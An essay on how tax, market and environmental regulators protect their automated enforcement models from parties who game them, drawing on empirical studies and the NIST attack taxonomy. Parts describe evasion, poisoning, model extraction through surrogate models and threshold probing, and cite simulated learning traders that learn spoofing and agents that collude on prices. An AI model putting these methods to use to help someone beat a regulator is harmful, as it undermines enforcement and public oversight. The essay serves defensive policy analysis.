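# How regulators can defend their automated models against parties that try to beat them

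## What models do regulators run, and how could someone beat them?

Regulators use automated models for work that officials once did by reading files. A tax authority runs a model over millions of returns to choose which ones to audit. A market supervisor runs one over trading records to find manipulation, and a central bank runs several over bank balance sheets to estimate what each bank would lose in a recession. The taxpayers, traders and banks have a stake in the results. A taxpayer who learns which entries attract an audit can change them, and a trader who learns which patterns set off an alert can avoid them.

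An adaptive adversary is a party that observes a model's decisions and adjusts its behaviour in response. It may be one accountant who remembers past decisions or a trading firm with machine-learning staff, and much of what it does may be legal. Computer scientists have studied such adversaries for more than twenty years, at first mostly in spam filtering. Regulators are in a worse position than spam-filter operators in one respect, because they usually owe the people they act against some explanation, which also gives those people information about the model.

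### Three kinds of model

Regulators use selection models to choose whom to examine. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of AI in US federal agencies, describes the Return Review Program, on which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) spent over $400 million. The program gives a fraud-risk score to every individual tax return that claims a refund. Such a score only ranks returns; in an audit, a human examiner still decides what the taxpayer owes.

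They describe in more detail the Form ADV Fraud Predictor, as it stood in 2020, a tool of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Investment advisers who manage more than $25 million must file a Form ADV every year, describing their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, much of it in free text. Software first converts the filings into usable text. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, then identifies each document's topics without anyone specifying them in advance. Finally, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) uses those topics and other information, such as what SEC staff noted in interviews and site visits, to sort advisers into high, medium and low priority. The SEC trained the random forest on past advisers whom staff had referred for enforcement. Staff receive each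 flag with a rough indication of which features mattered, and they decide whether to pursue it. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, still lists SEC tools for finding suspicious filings among his main examples, along with experiments at the Environmental Protection Agency with automated targeting of inspections.

Surveillance models monitor activity continuously and raise alerts. *From trades to balance sheets, Sebi widens its AI-powered surveillance net* (Tiwari, August 2026) reports that alerts from in-house models at the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) lead to most of its enforcement actions over trading, while its investigations of companies still start mostly from complaints. SEBI plans a similar model for quarterly results. The journalists Chakraborty and Bhatia, relying on an unnamed source, reported that SEBI acted against a unit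 of JPMorgan Chase six days after its systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction. An AI-generated alert was among the factors behind the case. SEBI has since lifted the trading ban, after impounding the alleged gains, and is still investigating. SEBI officials have to review and adjust the models' output so that decisions can withstand legal scrutiny.

Britain's equivalent is still partly a plan. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms and markets, wants to use agentic AI, which carries out a chain of steps without a person prompting each one. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive said only that the agency was "exploring" such a system as a first responder in wholesale markets, where it collects a billion rows of data a day. The National Law Review has since reported that the FCA intends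 to become an "agentic regulator", with a first-responder agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions. According to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*, the agency intends to keep human decision-making at the core of its regulatory actions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already runs a narrower tool, which scans public-sector tenders for patterns that may indicate a cartel among the bidders. The CMA uses the output to complement ordinary legal and economic analysis.

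Assessment models measure how much risk a party carries. The main example is the bank stress test, in which a central bank estimates each bank's losses in a hypothetical recession and uses the estimate to judge how much capital the bank needs. Officials write the scenario and choose the models. The test doesn't look for wrongdoing, and the cut-off matters less than it does in an audit. Where required capital rises and falls with the estimated loss, a bank gains from looking even slightly safer, and gains more the safer it looks.

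Human review is a weaker safeguard than these arrangements suggest. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. Reviewing alerts is also a weak defense against an opponent who tries to avoid triggering them, because the official can dismiss false alerts but never sees the cases that produced none.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most selection and surveillance models give each filing, firm or trade a score, where higher means more suspect. The regulator acts, for instance by opening an audit, when the score is at or above a threshold. A false alert is a flag on a party that has done nothing wrong. A missed case is a party that has done something wrong but scores below the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches some of the missed cases but produces more false alerts, and an agency with a fixed number of investigators can follow up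 only so many alerts.

Regulators see false alerts much better than missed cases, because investigators discover many false alerts when they open the file. Nobody discovers a missed case unless it surfaces some other way, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that an agency can never identify all of them. Their account of ATLAS, an SEC tool for spotting first-time insider traders, illustrates the problem. When the SEC tested ATLAS on past data, its models could predict all or nearly all proven instances of insider trading, but those were only the instances somebody had caught. The tool's trading records also came only from the SEC's past requests to brokers, which staff made because they already suspected something.

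Gaming means changing a model's inputs without changing the conduct or risk the regulator wants to measure. When gaming succeeds, the regulator misses a case it would have caught. A model that parties have learned to beat may therefore appear to the agency to be working well, because alerts fall and the remaining ones prove correct. If the agency then retrains the model on its own enforcement record, the training data may include the parties that escaped as examples of good behaviour.

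Gaming is easy to confuse with compliance because both lower the score. For example, an adviser's Form ADV might disclose that it steers clients into funds run by an affiliate, and the model might score that disclosure high. The adviser complies if it stops steering clients and files an accurate new form, which is what the regulator wants, but it games the model if it keeps steering them and rewrites the disclosure. The score might fall by the same amount either way. A regulator that tells parties what it is looking for should therefore expect some of both.

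(Gaming is not always harmful. Engstrom and colleagues mention the view that lax tax enforcement in the cash economy works as a form of redistribution. They still think gaming often makes a model less accurate.)

### The opponent's problem

The opponent's position fits into one line of algebra. A party has true features x, such as its real income or its real trades, and can present the regulator with x′ instead. It chooses x′ to make this as large as possible:

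V · P(x′) − C(x, x′)

V, the value of escaping, is the tax or profit the party keeps plus the penalty it avoids. P(x′) is the party's estimate of the chance that x′ scores below the threshold. C(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′, which may include advisers' fees, clumsier transactions and the risk that someone proves the report false. If the party reports honestly, x′ = x and the cost is zero.

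Suppose a firm's honest report would score 70, escaping is worth $50,000 to the firm, and each point off the score costs it $2,000. If the firm knows that the threshold is 50, it has to lower its score by slightly more than 20 points, which costs about $40,000 and leaves it about $10,000 ahead. It stops there because lowering the score further would cost more and bring no added benefit.

Now suppose the firm knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Getting to 50 still costs $40,000 but now gives an even chance of escape, worth $25,000. Guaranteeing escape by going down to 40 costs $60,000. No amount of faking pays, so the firm reports honestly and accepts the audit. But the firm's uncertainty can also hurt the regulator. At $1,500 a point, the same firm would fake all the way down to 40 and still gain $5,000, and its report would be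 further from the truth than if it had known the threshold.

Every defence affects some part of this expression. Secrecy limits what the party knows, which makes its estimate of P less accurate. A model that is harder to fool lowers the real chance of escape, whatever the party believes. Using data that are difficult to alter raises C.

Penalties are trickier because they can raise both V and C. A heavier penalty for misconduct deters some people from committing it, but it also raises V for anyone who already has, because they now have more reason to hide it. A penalty for filing a false report raises C, but only to the extent that the regulator can detect false reports.

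Working out how the model behaves also costs money, and a large firm can spread that cost over many filings. Engstrom and colleagues worry that, for a similar reason, the SEC's Form ADV tool may burden small investment firms more heavily, because they do not employ computer scientists who could reverse-engineer it. They have not measured this effect. If they are right, gaming changes which firms get examined as well as how many.

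### How knowledge of the model leaks

Some of this information becomes public through documents the regulator publishes. The SEC has published an inventory of its AI uses for 2025, and the account of the Form ADV tool in *Government by Algorithm* names the type of model, the kinds of features and the source of the training examples. A technically able adviser could use these details to decide what sort of copy to build, though they don't show which words to delete. Karanicolas still argues that agencies should err on the side of openness, withholding information only when its release would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest in release.

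Each audit, and each filing that draws no response, also gives outsiders some evidence of where the model's threshold lies. A taxpayer who files once a year learns slowly from this. An accounting firm can compare the experiences of thousands of clients, and a trading firm that sends orders all day gets far more evidence. Some parties may go further and probe the model, which means making submissions to learn how it responds.

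Insiders and contractors could also leak information about a regulator's model. A third of the 157 uses of AI that Engstrom and colleagues counted came from commercial suppliers. The company that provides the US patent office with its classification tool also sells services to patent applicants, and it advertises its experience with the office. Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that the company passed anything on, but a supplier in that position has a commercial reason to. They list less leakage among the advantages of building tools in-house.

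Finally, a party can learn about a model from the data it supplies. The party knows much of the model's input because it filled in the form, and it can compare its past filings with what happened next. A regulator reveals less this way if it draws on other sources, as the SEC does when it requests trading records from brokers.

With enough material from these routes, an outsider can build a surrogate model that approximates the regulator's. The outsider can then test draft reports on it privately, so the regulator sees only the version that passed.

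### What security researchers call these attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines three terms that regulators can also use.

Evasion, in NIST's sense, means altering an input to a model already in use so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Rewriting a disclosure so that it scores lower is an example. The term has no special connection with tax evasion, which need not involve fooling a model. Much of the research concerns mathematically optimised changes, often too small for a person to notice, but attackers in the field seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 that attackers had manipulated, using simple methods such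 as cropping, masking and blurring images. A regulator that prepares only for sophisticated attacks may therefore be unprepared for the simpler ones it faces.

Poisoning means supplying false data so that the model learns the wrong pattern. It is hard because the attacker needs some control over the training data, but there are documented cases. Attackers once sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the filter, like the other systems in their documented cases, kept updating itself on newly received material, and the attackers relied on that. Chakraborty and Bhatia name poisoning as a key challenge for SEBI because its systems take in social media posts that bots may have written.

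Engstrom and colleagues insist that enforcement models need continual updating because wrongdoers change their methods. Once the authorities learn to recognise one kind of illegal tax shelter, for example, the tax industry designs another, and the model catches the new one only if it resembles the old. Yet each update on fresh submissions gives wrongdoers a chance to poison the model. Updating less often gives them fewer chances but leaves the model trained on outdated schemes.

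Model extraction means learning about a model's internal structure or parameters by sending it queries. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an exact copy is impossible, and even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. But a party that wants to stay below a threshold needs only a decent approximation of the model in the region where its own reports fall. Vassilev and colleagues also say extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

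Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it fully, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. This group probably includes most regulated parties, who know what information a form asks for but not how much weight the model gives each item. In black-box experiments, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. That figure does not transfer directly to a tax authority, whose answer to a query may take months or never arrive. It is more worrying for a market supervisor that reacts within days to firms that trade continuously.

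### The defences in *Government by Algorithm*

Engstrom and colleagues propose a few defences. The right-hand column classifies each by the part of the opponent's problem it affects.

| Defence | What it acts on |
| --- | --- |
| Make the model more complex | Knowledge: harder to work out which features matter |
| Reconfigure the model periodically | Knowledge: last year's lessons go out of date |
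| Add randomness | Knowledge: past decisions are a poorer guide to the next one |
| Use traits the party cannot readily change | Cost of faking |
| Train the model against a simulated opponent | Chance of escaping |
| Punish breaches of disclosure and candour duties | Penalty |

They name generative adversarial networks as a way to train against an opponent, but strictly speaking these are pairs of networks that researchers use to produce synthetic data. Their description is closer to adversarial training, which trains a model on cases that a simulated opponent has altered to escape it.

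Engstrom and colleagues point out that all the technical measures that make a model harder to game are also likely to make it harder for the parties and the public to understand. Agency staff need to understand the model too. SEC technologists told the researchers that enforcement staff are often unmoved by a bare "high risk" label on an adviser and want to know which part of the disclosures triggered it. Investigators may therefore not use a model that is too opaque for advisers to game.

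A model that relies heavily on traits a party cannot change is harder to fool, but it also gives nobody a reason to behave better. For example, the year an adviser opened for business cannot be faked, but it also stays the same however well the adviser behaves.

The patent office already sanctions applicants who breach duties of disclosure, candour and good faith. Engstrom and colleagues add that sanctions work only with strong means of detecting violations, which can be expensive and difficult to set up. Agencies built models in the first place because they lacked such means.

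They write that "none of these reforms is a panacea". Sometimes, they argue, an agency should tolerate gaming in exchange for a more transparent and effective system. In other cases it may be best not to create an algorithm at all, especially if it would start an expensive arms race without improving results or public confidence. They do not say how to recognise such a case in advance. The opponent's problem offers a rough guide, since a model is likely to work badly where escaping detection brings a large gain and faking is easy. Guilty parties with good advice will then score below the threshold, and investigators will spend their time on the ones without it.

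## How much gaming happens, and what does machine learning add to it?

Successful gaming sets off no alert, so economists have had to measure it where they had a second source of data or where an unusually large number of parties fell just short of a threshold. Studies from Colombia, Spain and the United States are useful to compare because the parties, none of whom needed machine learning, knew different things: a formula in Colombia, a threshold in Spain and a schedule in the United States.

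### When the formula gets out

In the 1990s Colombia started using a score to decide who could receive welfare benefits. Municipal staff went door to door asking about housing, schooling, earnings and family members, and a computer program turned the answers into a number from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The score measured poverty rather than suspicion, but people gained from a low score, as they would under an audit model.

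Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. The government gave municipal officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before then, the number of people scoring just below 47 did not differ consistently from the number scoring just above. From 1998, clearly more people scored just below, and the gap grew until 2003.

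The timing isn't conclusive, because during these years many people were also learning that an interview alone did not bring benefits, as they had believed it did. Local politicians had also arranged extra interviews around elections. But a general change in incomes can't explain the jump, because the distribution is smooth through 47 in household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to look poor.

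Camacho and Conover then investigated how the cheating was done. They recalculated each score from the recorded answers and mostly got the same number, so the cheats had generally altered the answers and let the official program calculate the scores. Next they looked for families whose answers almost exactly matched another family's in the same municipality and month, and picked out the places and months where this was most common. They found about 415,000 suspicious records. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods. They all had the same schooling, earnings, possessions and score of 31, and the same person had entered the data.

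That is a little over 2% of the records, but the figure could be too high or too low. Some of the matches may be innocent, and an official who varied the answers would not show up.

Much of the cheating seems to have come from the people running the interviews rather than from the families. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. An increase of one standard deviation in competitiveness was associated with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in the jump. The jump was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, though Camacho and Conover call that evidence only suggestive. A regulator deciding who may see its formula should therefore consider its own data collectors as well as the parties it scores.

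### Known thresholds and known schedules

Spanish firms that wanted to avoid closer tax scrutiny had only a revenue threshold to guide them. Since 1995 the tax authority has had a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million a year in operating revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same tax rates and file the same information, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and its auditors are on average better qualified. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, looked for bunching, which is an excess of firms just below the threshold. They used the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of revenue away from the threshold and compared it with the actual number of firms near €6 million.

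More firms than expected reported revenue just below the line, and fewer than expected just above it. Firms in the affected range, including those that did not respond, reported on average about €94,000 (1.6%) less revenue than they otherwise would have. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that the firms that did respond lowered their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000. Dividing €94,000 by the smaller figure implies that at most about a third of the firms with a reason to stay below the line did so.

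The firms seem to have been avoiding the auditors. Spain also offered small firms a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, with a separate revenue limit, but firms did not cluster just below that limit.

It is harder to tell whether the firms sold less or only reported less. Firms just below the line reported unusually low wages and unusually high spending on materials relative to revenue. A real cut in sales alone could not explain both, so at least some of the firms were probably misreporting.

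Parties can exploit a schedule too. Many US monitors of particulate pollution run only one day in six, because daily sampling costs about twice as much, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the other five. The gap was over 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean.

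Zou ran several checks that make coincidence an unlikely explanation. He found no gap near sites that sampled every day, or near monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap disappeared where a site closed. Sites that sampled every third day had a gap of under 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although he found a response around some of those that were far from any daily monitor.

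A single factory would struggle to clean up a county's air for a day. Local governments can ask residents to drive less and use less energy, and they have a reason to, because it is the county that fails the standard. They were 10% more likely to issue such a warning on a monitored day, or about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined. These warnings can only be part of the explanation. In *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou studied a blunter method, switching the monitor off. They tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with local pollution alerts, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days.

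These averages look small partly because many parties did nothing and the rest gamed mainly when the stakes were high. The methods also miss some gaming, because bunching is visible only when parties aim for the same point. If Spain had kept its threshold secret, firms that wanted to avoid it would have stopped at different points, and there might have been no bunching to find even if more of them had misreported.

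### What automation could add

Most of this gaming was crude. Colombian officials copied one household thousands of times, and Spanish firms aimed for a number everybody knew. An opponent with machine learning could react faster, run many trials at once and search combinations of changes that no person would think to try. For example, a program could invent 45,000 different poor families about as easily as one, and a check for identical answers would miss them.

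A fast search helps little against a tax authority that takes months to respond. Running many trials requires either many filings or accounts, or a surrogate model. Most searches need the surrogate, because nobody can submit a million tax returns.

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, studied manipulation as something a trading program could learn. Their simulated trader holds two kinds of contract in a rising market, and its goal is to reach a target level of growth while keeping transaction costs down. They modeled this as a Markov decision process. The trader's state is its level of growth, which depends on the contracts it holds. At each step it chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning means finding the actions that bring the highest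 total reward.

The trader can buy or sell either contract honestly, do nothing, or choose a manipulative version of any trade. Honest trades sometimes fail because nobody will take the other side, and the manipulative versions can remove this obstacle. They represent spoofing, the illegal practice of placing large orders without intending to complete them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In a simulation on US share-index prices from early 1995, the manipulative strategy earned more than honest trading or holding the contracts.

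The researchers made manipulation one of the trader's options and decided in advance that it would work, though they did not instruct the trader to use it. The trader could therefore learn when manipulation is profitable, but it could not have invented it. The basic model also has no market supervisor, so it doesn't show whether such a trader would evade detection by a surveillance model.

The same researchers also model pinging, which I think is closer to a regulator's problem. (I.e. a trader places orders and cancels them almost at once, to find large orders that the market does not display.)

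The trader cannot see the hidden orders, so it keeps a probability for each possible state of the market and updates these probabilities after every observation. A party that probes a regulator's model faces a similar problem because it cannot see the threshold. Suppose a firm believes the threshold lies between 40 and 60, and the regulator audits every filing that scores at or above the threshold. If a filing that the firm expects to score 50 draws no audit, the firm can rule out the lower half of the range.

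In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) cite later research in which AI agents colluded on prices or manipulated markets. They use it to argue for an oversight system in which regulators would run their own agents to look for such patterns across firms.

Payment fraud is a closer comparison than simulated markets, because banks run real models against real opponents. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain why attacks on image classifiers do not transfer easily to fraud detection. An attacker can change almost any pixel in an image, but a fraudster cannot make a negative payment. The bank's model also uses features that combine many past transactions, which one new payment can alter only slightly. The fraudster also cannot change a payment after making it.

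These constraints make the search harder, but not impossible. Lunghi and colleagues think that a fraudster with enough stolen cards could learn what a weaker system lets through, even if the bank blocked some of the cards. Regulated firms face similar constraints, because the figures in a tax return must add up and many must match someone else's records.

### Warnings and actual cases

*Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 survey by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lists dangers, some of which have already happened. Criminals used deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates real people) of senior executives in a video conference to get a finance chief to transfer $25 million. Others combined stolen identity documents to create partly invented people, opened bank accounts in their names and got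 past facial recognition. These cases targeted companies, investors and banks' identity checks. None involved a regulated firm using machine learning against a regulator's own model.

The rest of the survey is mostly about what could happen. Money launderers could train a model on records of ordinary payments and use it to generate payments that look statistically normal. They could also train one on the authorities' published guidance, so that it learns which warning signs to avoid. FATF does not always distinguish possibility from fact. It first describes the imitation of ordinary payments as something that future launderers could do, and two pages later as something that AI already enables, without citing a case. It also says that several of its four scenarios draw on real cases, but does not say which ones.

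In one of these scenarios, a specialist in evading sanctions uses language models to search laws and company structures in many countries and rank the most promising routes. The same method could plausibly serve tax avoidance, where much of the work is reading rules and combining steps that are each legal. If it made new schemes easier to design, a selection model trained on old schemes would miss more of the new ones, even if the advisers designing them knew nothing about the model.

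The evidence for machine-learning attacks on regulators is therefore much thinner than the evidence for gaming in general. People have gamed known formulas, thresholds and schedules without machine learning. Simulations show that manipulation can be profitable for a learning trader under favourable assumptions, and FATF warns of worse, but neither is a proven case of a regulated firm using machine learning against a named regulator's model. Any such case would be hard to find, because a firm that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

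### Does the attacker have the advantage?

A familiar argument in computer security is that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to guard everything. This seems to apply to regulators too. A market supervisor has to watch every firm and every product, but a trader who wants to escape notice can concentrate on the one place where surveillance is poor. Automation makes this worse because it allows many attempts with little effort. If each altered filing has an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%.

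Some evidence from taxation supports the argument. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research on Ecuador and the United States, where tax authorities began to receive better information from third parties about firms' revenue. Firms responded by claiming higher expenses, which were harder to verify. Small US businesses raised theirs so much that their reported taxable income barely changed.

But the calculation assumes that failed attempts cost nothing. Let p be the chance that an attempt escapes, and q the chance that a failed attempt leads to an investigation that puts an end to the whole effort. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is then

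p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 1% and q at 10%, this comes to about 9%, however many attempts the opponent is willing to make. A heavy penalty can make a 9% chance not worth taking. The opponent can get around this by practising on a surrogate, where failures carry no penalty. How well that works depends largely on how closely the surrogate resembles the regulator's model.

The authority also has everyone's data, while each party has mostly its own. Any one of the 45,000 identical Colombian records would have looked unremarkable, and the cheating became visible only when they were compared. In Spain, firms must report the value of their transactions with suppliers and clients, and the tax authority compares the two parties' reports, so a firm that understates a sale risks a mismatch with its customer's report. An opponent who wants to look normal has to know what normal data looks like, which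 is why FATF treats the security of financial institutions' data as a critical challenge.

Data of this kind are more useful when somebody follows them up. Spanish firms bunched more in sectors that sell mainly to other businesses, where sales leave a longer paper trail, than in sectors such as restaurants and retail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that paper trails and auditors reinforce each other. The software cross-checked firms equally on both sides of the €6 million line, yet firms still bunched below it to avoid the extra auditors.

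Legal powers also help, because an authority can demand evidence that the model never received. FATF describes a financial institution that asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. The institution's software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. A tax authority can often compel such evidence, while a bank can only ask for it. However, the authority will usually ask only parties that already look suspicious.

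On balance, attackers seem to have a real advantage where the regulator relies on what a party writes about itself, as with expense claims or the free text in an adviser's disclosures. The advantage is much weaker where the regulator has a source the party does not control, such as a customer's records or satellite images.

### Who is able to game?

Engstrom and colleagues worried that large firms would find it easier than small ones to game a regulator's model. The field studies offer only indirect evidence on this. Zou found that large pollution gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products. That industry pollutes heavily and often runs below full capacity, so it may be able to cut back for a day. Well-timed pollution warnings were more common in states with a history of contesting the EPA's decisions. The ability to game therefore mattered as well as the motive, but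 the comparisons are between places, not between large and small firms.

Small firms may also have less need to game. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) cite figures that attribute 43% of the UK's tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid, to small firms. They add that in Italy and Denmark, people may fail to declare more than 40% of the income that no third party reports. A plumber who takes cash can leave it off the return without knowing anything about the authority's model. This is ordinary evasion rather than gaming, so it doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, but a regulator worried about sophisticated gaming by large firms could easily neglect a larger loss elsewhere.

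Machine learning might narrow the gap between large and small firms. Europol, the EU's police agency, told FATF that ready-made AI tools now let unskilled offenders commit crimes that used to require expertise, while skilled ones use AI to automate more complex attacks. Small regulated firms might get similar help from tax software whose supplier studies the authority's decisions and spreads the cost over thousands of customers. Those customers would tend to make similar changes at about the same time, so the authority might catch them the way Camacho and Conover caught the copied households.

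## Does keeping the model and its thresholds secret work?

The obvious response to gaming is to keep the model secret. In Colombia, people began to cluster just below the welfare threshold after officials received the formula, and Spanish firms could aim for €6 million only because they knew the figure. A regulator could hide several things, and hiding each one denies an opponent something different.

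| What the regulator hides | What an opponent cannot do without it |
| --- | --- |
| That a model exists | Know that there is anything to study |
| Its inputs | Know which entries to change |
| Its weights | Work out how far each change lowers the score |
| Its threshold | Know when to stop |
| The list of parties selected | Tidy up before the examination, or relax |
| The timing | Behave well only while somebody is looking |

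A regulator can rarely hide a model's existence for long, because it tends to appear in budgets and contracts. The model's inputs are hard to hide when the regulated party supplies them on a form, though the regulator can keep quiet about data it gets elsewhere. The weights are easier to hide, but replacing them if they leak means retraining and retesting the model. The timing of checks is easy to hide if nobody needs a schedule in advance, though the EPA publishes one for its pollution monitors.

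The threshold is usually the easiest item to hide. It is a single number, few staff need it, and an honest party can fill in the form without it. It is also the easiest to change, because the model can stay the same. But the regulator can't move it far, because auditors can handle only so many cases and need enough to stay busy. And some thresholds have to be public, such as one that decides who qualifies for a benefit.

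### The IRS's secret audit score

The IRS introduced its Discriminant Function (DIF) in 1969, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Discriminant analysis is a statistical method for finding the combination of entries that best separates two groups, here roughly the returns that need correcting and those that don't. The IRS fits its DIF formulas to data from its National Research Program, which examines a representative sample of returns.

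Much about DIF is public. *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023), a chapter of the IRS's staff manual, states that the IRS scores every individual return, as well as those of partnerships, trusts and corporations with less than $10 million in assets. It also explains how staff set the threshold, which the IRS calls the cutoff. In its example, staff need 1,000 returns of one type. The two highest bands of scores contain only 817, and adding the third brings the total to 1,644, so the cutoff is the bottom of the third band, a score of 735. For another type of return, the bottom of that band is 591.

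The IRS repeats this exercise every year, or more often if needed. The cutoff depends on how many returns the auditors can take and how everyone else scored. Taxpayers know neither when they file, so publishing the procedure reveals very little about where the cutoff will be.

The IRS withholds both the formulas and the score of each return. Keeping the scores secret matters because they could be used to work out a formula. If a score were a simple weighted sum of 30 entries, an adviser who had 31 sufficiently varied returns and their scores could solve for every weight and the constant. An adviser who knew only which of the 31 clients were audited would still largely have to guess the weights.

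Section 6103(b)(2) of the US tax code protects this secrecy by providing that no law requires the IRS to disclose "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns for examination" if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. In February 2019 an IRS lawyer advised that an individual DIF score requested in a lawsuit fits the statute's wording, and that the IRS needs no common-law privilege to withhold it (Tax Notes, *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure*, 2019).

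None of this shows that the secrecy reduces gaming. The IRS has never published the formula, so, unlike in Colombia, there is no period of openness to compare with. DIF is also only one route to an audit, so a taxpayer who obtained the formula could still be audited for another reason. DIF selected about 29% of the cases the IRS's small-business division closed in field audits in 2023, though TIGTA notes that the share varies widely from year to year.

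### What the IRS discloses about its newer models

TIGTA's audit describes several newer models, which the IRS trains on current returns instead of the results of past audits. One identifies issues for an examiner to review on individual returns that DIF has already selected. It learns how the lines of a return usually relate to each other, calculates an expected amount for every line the taxpayer filled in, and gives higher risk scores to lines that are further from that amount. The examiner receives the top three issues and may ignore them. The IRS uses a similar method to score whole returns from corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million.

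TIGTA published that much, along with the number of times a year the IRS runs each model. It blacked out many details of the training data and test results, and the characteristics that make a partnership "large" enough for a model of its own. I think this is a sensible balance, because a reader learns the method but would need a very large number of other people's returns to reproduce the expected amounts, which also change when the IRS retrains the model on the next year's returns. The IRS also withholds the scores from its own employees who screen the corporate returns.

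The agency's wider list of AI uses is less complete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 126 active uses at the IRS in June 2025. The IRS marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research that it need not report. In December 2024, it published 49 of the 107 uses on its internal list. A supplement from GAO (2026) gives details of 57 uses that could be made public.

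TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), an article in an accountants' magazine, accepts that the IRS has reason to speak only in general terms. It still objects that a list of 68 uses is no longer on the Treasury's website and that taxpayers learn little about specific algorithms.

Some of the gaps are accidental, and an agency will struggle to protect models it has lost track of. GAO found that the IRS had left several AI tools for building criminal cases out of its internal inventory. The IRS also began work in November 2022 on a system for spotting possible insider threats, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

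Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a model works badly. TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its deployed models do better than the methods they replaced. Taxpayers could not have discovered this from the published material, but TIGTA had access to staff and internal records. It then published a censored report. Inspections like this give the public some assurance without revealing the formula to opponents, although they depend on the inspector asking the right questions.

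### When does disclosure help people cheat?

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that governments and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure, which leads to harmful gaming only when several conditions hold at once. Judges, however, have accepted the argument that taxpayers who saw their DIF scores could learn to lower them.

Disclosure helps a party cheat only if three conditions hold. The party must be able to change an input. That input must be only weakly connected with what the regulator wants to know, so that the party can change it and otherwise carry on as before. And the benefit of the change must outweigh the burden of making it, including the burden of adjusting any other inputs that have to change with it. If a party responds to disclosure by actually complying, disclosure has done some good.

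A small business owner can move a cost from one accounting heading to another in seconds, often without changing the profit or the tax. Many honest businesses use either heading. If a large entry under one of them raises the score, publishing its weight helps anyone recording a false cost choose a safer heading. This example meets all the conditions, so the authority should keep the weight secret.

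Where employers report wages directly to the tax authority, the authority can safely announce that it compares their figures with those on employees' returns. An employee can't change the employer's figure without the employer's help, and if the return shows a lower one, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. The announcement will deter some people who were thinking of leaving out part of their wages.

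Cofone and Strandburg conclude that agencies can often publish the list of inputs while keeping the weights secret, as banks and credit bureaus do. They also generally favor disclosing what the model tries to predict. A prisoner who learns that a parole model predicts rearrest cannot change that choice but can object that rearrest is a poor measure of violence.

I find their general argument convincing, but two parts of it look too optimistic for tax. They expect false input to matter little, because a question on a form already reveals that the answer counts, and because agencies can rely on third parties' data. But much of a business's tax return can't be checked against such data, and the form doesn't reveal how much each answer counts. They also expect complexity to protect a model, since people would have to coordinate changes to many inputs. That is a smaller obstacle for a program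 that can try thousands of combinations on a surrogate model than for a person with a spreadsheet.

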